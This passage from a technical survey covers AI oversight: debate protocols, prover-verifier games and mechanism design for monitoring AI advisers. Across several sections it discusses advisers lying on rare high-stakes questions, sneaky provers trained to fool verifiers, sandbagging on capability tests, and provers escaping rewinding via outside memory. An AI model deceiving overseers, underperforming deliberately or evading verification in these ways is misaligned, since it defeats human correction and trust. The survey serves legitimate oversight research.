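An honest Alice can therefore count on winning only if her argument is stable. A split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. If it needs only a majority and two-thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is about 4 however many there are. The possible reward also grows by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice can win back whatever she lost earlier to Bob's false estimates.

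If Alice is right but can't find a stable argument, she loses, so the protocol rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. Even with a stable argument, an honest Alice can count on an average reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/256 of the largest reward in the final round. Bob has to keep her gains from lying well below that, and the computation he needs grows with the inverse square of the gain he allows.

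The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns in its research agenda that an advanced system might control where its rare failures occur. An adviser that is honest on 99% of questions could lie on the ones that matter most.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice again splits her claim, but this time she says which subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion depends too much on a few of them, in which case she loses immediately, or picks one at random for the next round. He doesn't have to estimate anything or know which subclaims are false.

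In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 of them, or two-thirds, support the assumption. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 are false entries. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance of catching a lie. For any large number of papers, the chance is at least

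(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single false entry could reverse the majority. One random check would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new protocol, he can instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

Li and colleagues measure the sensitivity of any kind of argument with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. For the 66 papers, Bob can give each a weight of 1/17, because reversing the majority takes at least 17 errors, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. For the 50 papers, each needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50. If Bob picks subclaim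 i with probability tᵢ/ρ, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ whenever the conclusion is false.

Each paper may need its own argument, so the debate continues for d levels before a person checks the final subclaim. Bob follows the lie through all d levels with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table compares three kinds of argument, each three levels deep with 99 subclaims at every level.

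| What Alice says at each level | ρ | Minimum chance that one debate exposes a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the 99 are true, and a majority is enough | about 4 | 1 in 64 |
| 50 of the 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are necessary | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

The full argument has 99³ = 970,299 final subclaims in every case. With a two-thirds majority at each level, about 300 debates, each ending in a single human judgment, are enough to expose a lie 99% of the time. If all 99 subclaims are necessary, random checks have no advantage over reading the whole argument.

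Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment for any of these arguments, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 subclaims. Li and colleagues' approach uses much less computation but requires more human judgments.

They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without knowing more about how people judge. They give the checker every advantage, including the complete argument and an honest Bob, and count every question about what a person would say, whether Bob or the judge asks it. A checker that asks only m questions must leave most of the final subclaims unexamined. Li and colleagues show that there is always some set of these subclaims that would reverse the main conclusion if their answers changed, and that the checker examines with probability at most m/ρᵈ. Unless it happens to look there, a true argument and a false one appear identical. To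 be right in both cases with probability 1 − ε, the checker needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) · ρᵈ.

Reaching 99% reliability takes at least 63 questions for the two-thirds majority at depth three, and at least 122,500 for the bare majority of 50. The proof assumes that the final subclaims are all different questions, since one answer would settle them all if they were the same question repeated.

### How much honesty depends on the opponent

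Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would have Nash equilibria in which honesty is the best response to an opponent who is also playing well. The proofs for their idealized game and for doubly-efficient debate show the stronger result that honesty is a dominant strategy, because the honest debater has one strategy that wins against every opponent. In the original game, carrying out that strategy may take unlimited computing power.

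Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee. An honest Alice with a stable argument can still beat any Bob. Every dishonest Alice can be beaten by some Bob, but his winning estimates depend on her strategy, so there may be no single Bob who beats them all. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits first and Bob responds. Li and colleagues restore the dominant strategy with a protocol in which Bob chooses his subclaims by a fixed rule. The rule works against any Alice and on each question, not just on average.

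This matters for training because both debaters keep changing. Bob may learn to counter Alice's current strategy but not her next one, and Alice can gain by lying until he adapts. If honesty is a dominant strategy, it is rewarded at every stage of training, however badly the opponent plays. Li and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable and practical. However, their result is purely theoretical, and it identifies which behavior earns the most reward without showing that a training algorithm will find it.

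### Human judgment as a black box

The newer protocols treat human judgment as an oracle, which answers any question in one step and whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The debaters can consult it too, which represents their ability to predict what people would say.

The black box is also the theoretical reason for having two advisers. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The verifier translates the problem into equations between polynomials and tests them at random numbers, where a false equation almost certainly fails. But the verifier must then evaluate every part of the problem at those numbers, including any human judgment it contains. A manager can judge whether a log line is serious, but not how serious it would be if each yes-or-no detail were replaced by a number such as 17.

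A result relativizes if it still holds when everyone has access to the same oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their work on doubly-efficient debate that Shamir's theorem does not relativize. The PSPACE result for debate does, because its proof only matches the debaters' turns to the "there is" and "for every" in the problem and doesn't depend on how the judge reaches the final verdict. Nobody can write human judgment down as a formula, so a proof about AI oversight must relativize to apply to human judges.

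With additional assumptions, one adviser can be enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) develops single-prover protocols for calculations that consult an oracle. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols need either a calculation whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, or an oracle with a simple algebraic structure. The first condition is a special case of low block sensitivity. The second gives the verifier some knowledge of what is inside the oracle, and Li and colleagues' lower bound implies that any protocol for more sensitive arguments needs some such knowledge. They think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but leave open whether a weaker assumption about it would help.

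The proofs also define the right answer as whatever answer the oracle gives. If people consistently mistake a certain fatal error for a routine warning, the debater who predicts their mistake wins, much as Friedl and colleagues' system could learn to predict an engineer's labels instead of whether the code was correct. The probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate allows people to disagree, but it leaves open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

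Even rare mistakes can be serious when a protocol depends on many judgments. In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest Alice has to win all 300 debates, because a single loss counts as proof that she lied. If people wrongly reject 1% of true final subclaims, and their mistakes are independent, she will lose at least one debate about 95% of the time.

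## Prover-verifier games: answers a limited verifier can check

Debate protects the company only if one of the two advisers knows where the other is wrong and has a reason to say so. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that two AI systems may differ in ability and that neither may have an incentive to tell the truth. For example, two copies of the same model could both have an incentive to get the migration approved. The company might do better to hire one adviser and believe only what that adviser can prove. It would then need a checking procedure that is complete and sound and takes far less knowledge than finding the answer.

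### Interactive proofs and paid proofs

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff extended the idea of a proof from a document to a conversation, in which a powerful prover and a weak verifier exchange messages before the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. Suppose the adviser claims that two diagrams show different networks, not the same network drawn twice. The company secretly picks one diagram, redraws it with the servers shuffled, and asks the adviser which one it picked. If the networks differ, a capable adviser can always tell. If they are the same, the redrawn diagram could have come from either original, so the adviser has to guess. A lying adviser has less than one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row, and the company never has to compare the diagrams itself.

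Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, dropped the check and relied on payment alone. Suppose the new database has 20 on-off settings, which makes 1,048,576 combinations, and the company wants to know how many of them let the database start. The adviser states a number, and the company tries one combination at random. Write q for the adviser's number divided by 1,048,576, and b for the result of the trial, which is 1 if the database starts and 0 if it doesn't. The company pays

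2 − 2(q − b)².

This is the Brier score, doubled and with a constant added so that it is never negative. If the true share of working combinations is p and the adviser reports q, the adviser's expected payment is 2(q − p)² below the maximum. The adviser therefore does best to state the exact count, and the company gets the right number without verifying it.

Azar and Micali proved that a paid proof with a single message can handle every problem of counting solutions, which an ordinary one-message proof almost certainly can't do. The advantage disappears when the two sides may exchange many messages, because both kinds of proof can then handle the same class of problems, PSPACE.

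Paid proofs have the same weaknesses as scoring rules. An adviser whose count is off by one loses about two trillionths of a point, so almost any outside interest in a wrong answer would outweigh the loss. Later work such as *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) therefore studies how much payment the prover loses for a wrong answer when the verifier's budget is fixed. An ordinary interactive proof doesn't depend on payment, because it is sound whatever the prover's reason for wanting a false claim accepted.

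### Who commits first

Somebody has to design an interactive proof by hand, and nobody has designed one for the claim that a migration plan is sound. Anil and colleagues proposed letting two neural networks work out a method of proof by playing a game. The prover sees a yes-or-no question and sends one message. The verifier, a weaker network, sees the question and the message and states a probability that the answer is yes. Their losses are

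verifier: −log(probability given to the correct answer)

prover: −log(probability given to "yes").

The prover always argues for "yes", so the two networks cooperate when "yes" is correct and oppose each other when it isn't.

What the prover and verifier learn depends on the order in which they commit to their strategies. A strategy here is a network's complete set of weights, which determines its response to every question. The simplest task Anil and colleagues study is easy to restate in terms of the migration. Half of all plans are sound and half are faulty. Only sound plans have a log of a successful rehearsal, and only faulty plans have a log of a failed one. The adviser can attach the log or send nothing.

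If the company commits first, it can announce that it will accept only plans with a log of a successful rehearsal. Only advisers with sound plans can attach one, and they will, so the company makes no mistakes. If it announced instead that it would accept any plan without a log of a failure, every adviser with a faulty plan would send no log and be accepted. A company that foresees this won't choose the second rule. In general, when the verifier moves first, the prover will exploit any gap in its rule, so the verifier's best choice is a complete and sound rule, if one exists among the rules it can follow.

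Now suppose the adviser commits first. If it commits to attaching logs to sound plans, the company learns to treat a missing log as a sign of a fault. The company then gives faulty plans zero probability of being sound, and the adviser's loss on them is infinite. If the adviser commits to never sending anything, the company assigns every plan a probability of 0.5, and the adviser's loss is 0.69. Partial information is also worse for the adviser than silence. If its messages led the company to assign 0.9 to half the plans and 0.1 to the other half, its average loss would be 1.20. The company's probabilities average 0.5 whatever the adviser does, and a logarithmic loss rises more when a probability falls below 0.5 than it drops when a probability rises above 0.5 by the same amount. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of drowning out the truth.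 The failure depends on the form of the loss, since an adviser rewarded in proportion to the stated probability would be indifferent between silence and candor.

A different failure occurs when the verifier sees the question before it chooses its strategy. Suppose the company writes a new acceptance rule for each plan and judges the rule by whether it gets that plan right. For a sound plan, the rule "always accept" is perfect, and for a faulty one, so is "always reject". Neither rule examines any evidence, and neither would help with the next plan. This is the trivial verifier, and it appears in four of the eight possible orders:

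| Order in which strategies and question are fixed | Are equilibria complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Nothing |
| Prover and verifier together, then question | Some are | Each may ignore the other |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | The prover sends no information |
| Four orders in which the verifier chooses after the question | No | The verifier encodes the answer and checks nothing |

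When the company and its advisers choose at the same time, the company may ignore all logs because advisers never send them, and advisers may never send them because the company ignores them. For the simple task, however, Anil and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient training avoids this outcome as long as each message has some chance of being sent at the start. They also proved that when the prover chooses first, training ends with the prover sending no messages.

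In a harder test, the verifier had to say whether a 10-by-10 image contained a small plus sign of a particular color, but it could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. If there wasn't one, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier learned to reject that patch.

### More than one message

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed that this game can settle only problems in NP if the prover sends a single message. If the verifier can ask questions, the game with one prover can settle problems up to PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches. With two provers who can't communicate with each other, it can settle problems beyond PSPACE.

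Hammond and Adam-Day also found that verifier-first equilibria can stop corresponding to sound proofs when the players have more freedom in choosing their strategies. They restore the correspondence by using worst-case losses. A verifier that judges 99 plans correctly but is always fooled by the hundredth has a small average loss but the largest possible worst-case loss. With worst-case losses, a proof system is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium. Ordinary training minimizes average loss over examples, so it may not reach the equilibrium the theorem describes.

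The researchers tested several versions of the game on short Python programs. GPT-4o-mini inserted a subtle bug into half of the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as prover and GPT-4o-mini as verifier. Verifiers that could question one or two provers did around 11% better than a verifier trained alone, the largest gain of any version. But the lone verifier had learned to reject too many programs, and a corrected training method made it much more accurate, so part of the gain may be due to how poorly it was first trained.

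### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the one-message game to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. They wanted solutions that people could check easily, a property they called legibility, and used a small model in place of the human checker. The provers and verifiers came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

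Each round had two phases:

1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They then trained the prover in two roles. As the helpful prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

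OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's answers to one problem changed during training. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and then correctly multiplied by 5 to get 75. Each successful trick became training data for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover generally needed more training to find a new one.

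For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it solved each problem several times and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text. To measure legibility, they gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgments. People made nearly twice as many errors on the correctness-only prover's solutions as on the original model's. Over the rounds of the game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, and ended up about as accurate as with the original model.

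These results are good evidence that writing for a small model can also make text easier for people to check. The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge in later rounds is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten participants who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute led to unstable training and rambling solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

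### The cost of legibility

The helpful prover was legible, but according to OpenAI its accuracy improved only half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues called this difference a legibility tax. They suspected that it arose partly because the model had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to prove it, and they suggested having a second model rewrite the solution for the reader.

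Kim and Lee's decoupled game separates solving a problem from making the solution checkable. A solver first learns to answer correctly, and the researchers then freeze it. A faithful translator turns its solution into a proof that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes convincing proofs of wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness required the prover to answer every question correctly, while Kim and Lee's requires only that the verifier accept the translation whenever its answer is correct.

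They prove that the equilibria in which the verifier leads are exactly those in which the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. When the solver's answer is wrong, a faithful translator must still defend that answer, which makes it a second attacker whose proof the verifier must reject. The training differs from the theorem here by penalizing the translator for making a wrong answer too convincing.

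In the experiment, Llama-2-7b-chat was the solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B was the verifier. On 1,024 test problems in grade-school mathematics, the accuracies were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in Kirchner and colleagues' game | 22.3% |

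The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The design nearly guarantees this, since a translator that copies the final answer is as accurate as the solver. Some of the single prover's lower accuracy may also have come from having no room to reason before writing its proof.

It is much less certain that the translations are easier to check, because Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. One of their examples asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 one day and three times as many the next. By the eighth round, the faithful translator worked out that 3 × 42 = 126 and then gave the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same solution but gave the answer as 126. A hurried reader could easily prefer the sneaky version, since its answer matches its last line of working. *Measuring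 Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise warns that reasoning can look coherent at each step and still skip something that only a strong model can fill in.

### Proofs that consult human judgment

A program can grade answers to mathematics problems, but the claim that a migration is safe may depend on thousands of human judgments. The single-prover protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* can handle such a claim if it is robust, meaning that it would still hold if a fraction ε of the judgments changed.

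Suppose the adviser classifies 10,000 log entries as serious or routine and concludes from the pattern that the old system is overloaded. Suppose also that this conclusion would still hold if 5% of the entries were misclassified. If the conclusion is false, the adviser must have misclassified more than 500 entries, and a person who checks 90 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one error. The number of checks depends on the error tolerance ε, here 5%, and not on the number of entries. This works only if the adviser can't change its other answers after learning which ones the person will check, so the protocol makes it commit to its answers at the start by sending short checksums of them. The adviser must also prove that the conclusion follows from the answers, so that the company doesn't have to repeat the calculation.

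In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) rely on the company running the AI adviser on its own machines. The company can save the adviser's state after the adviser has settled its answers, ask about one entry, restore the saved state, and ask about another. The adviser can't adapt an answer to the other questions because it has no memory of them. In an experiment with a small image classifier in place of the human judge, the verifier needed a median of about 76 judgments, even for computations that used up to 67 million. The chance of accepting a false result was at most one in a trillion. For so few checks to be that reliable, the computations must have been able to survive errors in roughly 30% of the judgments.

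Many questions about safety aren't robust. If one fatal log entry can ruin the migration, an adviser can hide it by falsifying only one judgment in 10,000. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests that asking several people and taking the majority can make a task robust. A majority vote protects against scattered human errors, but it doesn't help much against a targeted lie. With three people per entry, the adviser would have to falsify two judgments out of 30,000, which is an even smaller share.

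The person may also make mistakes while checking, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets separate limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If those limits are 10% and 5%, a false claim passes one round at most 15% of the time, and three independent rounds less than 0.4% of the time. But if a claim is rejected for failing any of the three rounds, the person could also mistakenly reject up to 14% of true claims.

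### Provers that weren't part of the training

In the games with neural networks, a learned verifier is largely sound only against the provers it trained with. The theorems describe exact equilibria, while training exposes the verifier to a limited set of tricks. The verifier may not even have learned to check anything. After the first round of Kirchner and colleagues' game, a very small model could identify which prover had written a solution from superficial features. If the verifier had relied on the same features, a new prover with a different style could have fooled it. By the last round, the small model could no longer distinguish the two provers, which makes this shortcut less likely.

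Anil and colleagues tried to answer the objection by attacking the verifier after training. They froze it and kept training the prover against it, and also adjusted individual messages directly to make them as convincing as possible. In the image task, at least 99% of the claims the verifier accepted were still true. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of these provers could fool it within 8,000 training steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept working until the fourth round. These tests show that fooling the verifier becomes harder, but they can't rule out a convincing false proof that nobody has found. Kirchner and colleagues ask only for soundness against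 provers from the same model family, so even the guarantee they aim for wouldn't cover a later, stronger adviser. Each attack also trains a model to deceive, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn that this skill could carry over to manipulating people.

The objection doesn't apply to proofs designed by hand. The main protocol of Guan and colleagues is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, whether or not anyone has trained against them. But the prover must have no memory that survives rewinding. An adviser that can save notes to an outside server could remember earlier questions and adapt its answers. Some of the protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* work without rewinding, but the most efficient ones are sound only against provers with limited computing power and rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

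Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum (2024) combine training with a fixed verifier. Their "self-proving models" learn to convince a hand-designed verifier that is sound against every prover. If training goes badly, the verifier rejects some correct answers, but it doesn't become easier to fool. The approach requires a problem that already has an interactive proof, such as an exact calculation. The company could use it to check the arithmetic in a migration plan, but not the judgment that a line in the log is harmless.

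## Debate and prover-verifier games read as mechanism design

A company that announces how it will check an adviser's claims, and what the adviser receives if they pass, has written a mechanism in Hurwicz's sense. Debate and prover-verifier games are therefore mechanisms, although most of their theory comes from computer science. Their main ideas have rough counterparts in economics:

| Debate and prover-verifier games | Mechanism design |
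|---|---|
| Protocol | Mechanism |
| Verifier that moves first | Principal that commits to its rules |
| Completeness and soundness | Truth-telling constraints |
| Questions put to people | Costly verification |
| Zero-sum reward | Transfers between agents |

A debate protocol corresponds almost exactly to a mechanism, because it sets who may say what, how the judge reaches a verdict and what each debater then receives.

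A verifier that moves first also closely resembles a principal that commits, but economists usually have to assume that the principal will keep its word. Myerson's mediator makes honesty worthwhile by sometimes blocking a trade that would help both sides, even though everyone involved would like the trade to go through once both have told the truth. A complete and sound verifier has no such reason to abandon its rule. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of their game in which the verifier leads is also a Nash equilibrium, so the verifier wouldn't gain by changing its rule in response to the prover's strategy.

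Soundness has less in common with a truth-telling constraint, because only the latter depends on what the adviser wants. A sound check therefore makes honesty the adviser's best policy only if the company also rewards the adviser for admitting that it can't support a claim. Suppose a check passes true claims at least 95% of the time and false ones at most 15% of the time, and a claim that passes earns one point. If admitting "I can't show that this plan works" earns nothing, an adviser with a bad plan loses nothing by claiming that it works. If the admission earns 0.55 points, an adviser with a good plan gains at least 0.4 points on average by claiming that it works, and one with a bad plan gains at least 0.4 by making the admission.

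In economic models of costly verification, the principal can pay to find out whether a report is true. If an undetected lie gains the liar one point and a detected one loses the liar nine, the principal needs to check only about one report in ten. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) shows that a version of the revelation principle still holds in such a setting. In debate, verification uses human judgments, each of which settles only one subclaim. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, one debate about a three-level argument with two-thirds majorities may expose a lie only one time in 64, so the judge needs about 300 debates. A principal able to impose fines could hold a single debate and fine an exposed liar 64 times the value of winning. Even if people wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims, an honest adviser would expect to gain about 0.35 times the value of winning. But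 the fine deters only an adviser that cares about it, whereas 300 debates will probably expose the lie regardless.

A zero-sum reward is a transfer from the loser of a debate to the winner, so it always balances, unlike the Clarke–Groves payments. But economists add transfers to whatever the agents already gain from the decision, while the theory of debate assumes that the debaters care only about winning. If two AI debaters both want the migration to go ahead, moving points between them doesn't remove that shared interest.

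### Where the revelation principle fails

The revelation principle is of little use for designing debates. Under it, the company could replace any debate with a mechanism in which both advisers report all their private information and a mediator argues on their behalf. For the migration, each report would include every log, every line of code and whatever the adviser had learned from other migrations. The mediator would need the skill of both debaters to use these reports. Economists can set this problem aside because they assume the principal can process any report effortlessly, but the company needs a debate because it can't.

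The principle can also fail for reasons unrelated to computing power. The standard proof assumes that any adviser can imitate any other. In 1986, Green and Laffont studied partial verification, in which each adviser can send only some of the possible false reports.

Suppose vendors have completed zero, one or two successful rehearsals of the migration, and each vendor can fake the records of one rehearsal but not of two. The company wants to hire every vendor with at least one real rehearsal and no others. If it hires everyone who claims at least one, vendors with none will fake one. If it hires only vendors who claim two, those with two qualify honestly, those with one fake a second, and those with none can't qualify. The company then hires exactly the vendors it wants, but only because those with one rehearsal lie. No truthful mechanism can do as well, because it would have to hire vendors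 who report one rehearsal, and vendors with none can send that report too.

The proof fails because of the mediator. A vendor with one rehearsal would tell the mediator the truth, and the mediator would report two. But a vendor with no rehearsals could tell the mediator it had one, and the mediator would again report two, which the vendor could never have claimed by itself. *Strategy-Proof and Non-Wasteful Multi-Unit Auction via Social Network* (2019) gives the general explanation that adding a mediator can expand the set of possible manipulations.

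Imitation in this example isn't transitive. A vendor with no rehearsals can pass for one with a single rehearsal, who can pass for one with two, but a vendor with none can't pass for one with two. Green and Laffont's nested range condition excludes such cases by requiring that if one type can imitate another, it can also send every report the other can. According to *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020), this condition is necessary and sufficient for truthful mechanisms to achieve everything that other mechanisms can. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best mechanism without the revelation principle is NP-hard, even with two possible decisions and agents who all want the same thing, so no method is likely to be fast on every large case.

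### AI systems with unknown aims and abilities

Bergemann and colleagues apply partial verification to AI systems whose aims, abilities and knowledge are all unknown to the designer. Systems can hide abilities but not fake them, so imitation is transitive. If system A can do everything system B can do, A can also imitate any system that B can imitate. Their proof of the revelation principle relies on this transitivity.

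In their model, the system first makes a report, which could be a test score, a proposed plan or a record of past behavior. The mechanism then recommends what to do and sets rewards or permissions. The system may learn more before it acts. The mechanism must secure honesty and obedience together, because a system that gains nothing from feigning weakness alone or from disobeying alone might still gain by feigning weakness to get looser rules and then disobeying.

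Their example of deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, can be adapted to the migration. The weekend runs from time 0 to time 1, and the right moment to switch to the new database, θ, is equally likely to be any time in between. The AI system will observe θ but prefers to switch later than θ by b, its bias. The company's loss is the squared distance between the actual switch time and θ. If the company knew b, it would set a deadline of 1 − b. A weak system must switch by 0.8 because it can't keep the two databases synchronized after that, while a strong one has no such limit.

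Suppose the strong system has a bias of 0.1 and the weak one a bias of 0.3. The company sets a deadline of 0.9 for a system that passes a capability test and 0.7 for one that fails. The weak system would prefer the later deadline but can't pass the test, and the strong one has no reason to fail it deliberately. The company does as well as if it had known both biases.

If the biases are reversed, the company would like to give the strong system a deadline of 0.7 and let the weak one continue until 0.8, but the strong system would then fail the test on purpose. The company's best option is to ignore the test and set one deadline, at about 0.78 if the two systems are equally likely. Capability tests can thus help control a misaligned system, but mainly when more capable systems are also better aligned.

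Bergemann and colleagues also characterize the behavior that can be produced by rewards that depend on the report and the action but not on the state of the world. Suppose a policy requires a system with a bias of 0.1 to switch at 0.8 when the right moment is 0.2, and at 0.2 when the right moment is 0.8. If the system swapped the two instructions, its total reward would be unchanged because it would still take each action once, but both switches would come much closer to the times it prefers. No reward schedule can therefore make it follow both instructions.

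In general, there must be no cycle of situations in which the system would gain in total by doing in each situation what the policy prescribes for the next. Similarly, there must be no cycle of systems, each able to imitate the next, that would gain in total if each made the next one's report and then chose its own best action. A policy can be implemented if and only if it passes the first test and the company can choose supporting rewards that pass the second. If there are finitely many systems, situations and actions, a computer can check a given policy quickly, but finding the best policy is harder.

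### A weak monitor for a strong actor

A company may use a weaker but more trusted model to supervise a stronger one. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, the monitor can tell how biased the actor is, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but doesn't know the right moment to switch. The monitor also has a bias, w, and would like the switch to happen at θ + w. The company can give it one of three powers:

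- Under binary approval, the monitor either lets the actor choose freely or imposes a switch at 0.5.
- Under delegation, it decides which times the actor may choose.
- Under reward design, it can attach any reward to each time.

The table applies their formulas to a monitor with a bias of 0.1.

| Monitor's power | Company's loss, actor unbiased | Company's loss, actor's bias 0.3 | Monitor's loss, actor unbiased | Monitor's loss, actor's bias 0.3 |
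|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary approval | 0 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Delegation | 0.003 | 0.063 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Reward design | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |

Under binary approval, the monitor lets both kinds of actor choose freely. Under delegation, it sets a deadline of 0.9 for the biased actor. It also stops the unbiased actor from switching before 0.2, because the monitor prefers later switches. Under reward design, it makes either actor switch at θ + 0.1, the monitor's preferred time.

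Giving the monitor more power never makes the monitor worse off, but it can make the company worse off. The company does best with binary approval if the chance that the actor is biased is below about 9%, with delegation if it is between 9% and 12%, and with reward design if it is higher, because the actor's bias is then a bigger threat than the monitor's.

The company can avoid this trade-off by restricting which rewards the monitor can choose. The monitor reports the actor's bias as b̂, and an actor that switches at time a during the weekend receives a reward of −2b̂a. If the report is accurate, this reward exactly cancels the actor's bias. But a monitor with a bias of 0.1, supervising an actor with a bias of 0.3, would report 0.2, leaving the actor with a bias of 0.1.

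To prevent this, Bergemann and colleagues also let the actor choose two more switching times, one far too early and one far too late. The company needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. If that limit is 0.1 in either direction, the company can use times −0.6 and 1.6, each with a bonus of 0.36 added to the formula. The bonus is just large enough that the actor chooses 1.6 whenever it would still like to switch after time 1, and −0.6 whenever it would like to switch before time 0. Neither happens after an accurate report. But if the monitor reports 0.2 instead of 0.3, the actor switches at 1.6 whenever θ is above 0.9. The monitor's expected loss is then 0.030, compared with 0.010 for telling the truth, so it reports honestly, the actor switches at θ, and the company loses nothing.

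This solution requires the company to accept a disastrous switch whenever the monitor lies or makes a mistake. If the monitor's honest reports were off by 0.05 in either direction, the company's expected loss would be about 0.022, compared with 0.0125 under reward design. The menu therefore suits a monitor that may be biased but is very accurate.

### Making several systems discipline each other

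In 1988, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that an auctioneer can capture all of the bidders' gains if each bidder's private information is informative about the others'. Bergemann and colleagues use the same idea to control AI systems.

Suppose a plan is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and two AI reviewers check it. If it is sound, neither finds a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one does, and each reviewer is equally likely to be the one who finds it. The company wants both reviewers to proceed only if the plan is sound, but each reviewer prefers to proceed regardless. A reviewer that finds a fault is certain that the other found nothing. A reviewer that finds nothing thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other found nothing either.

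As in peer prediction, the company scores each report by how well it predicts the other report, using a version of the Brier score. A reviewer that finds a fault has an expected score of 1 for reporting it and 0.78 for hiding it. A reviewer that finds nothing has an expected score of 0.56 for saying so and 0.33 for inventing a fault. The company also subtracts whatever each reviewer gains from proceeding and prohibits every action except the one it wants.

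The purpose is broader than in ordinary peer prediction because a report can cover a system's aims and abilities as well as its evidence. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the company can implement any behavior the systems are capable of, provided that it knows what each type of system believes about the others and no two types hold the same beliefs. If two types' probabilities for the other system's report differ by only one percentage point, the company would have to multiply the scores by 5,000 to outweigh a stake of one point.

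Rewards can also make systems compete through their actions. Suppose two AI systems each switch one database, and both should do so at θ. The first prefers to switch 0.2 late and the second 0.2 early. The company doesn't know the size of these biases, but knows that they are equal and opposite. In this case, Bergemann and colleagues' rewards amount to a penalty on disagreement. If D is the time between the two switches, each system loses

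½ · (1/η − 1) · D²,

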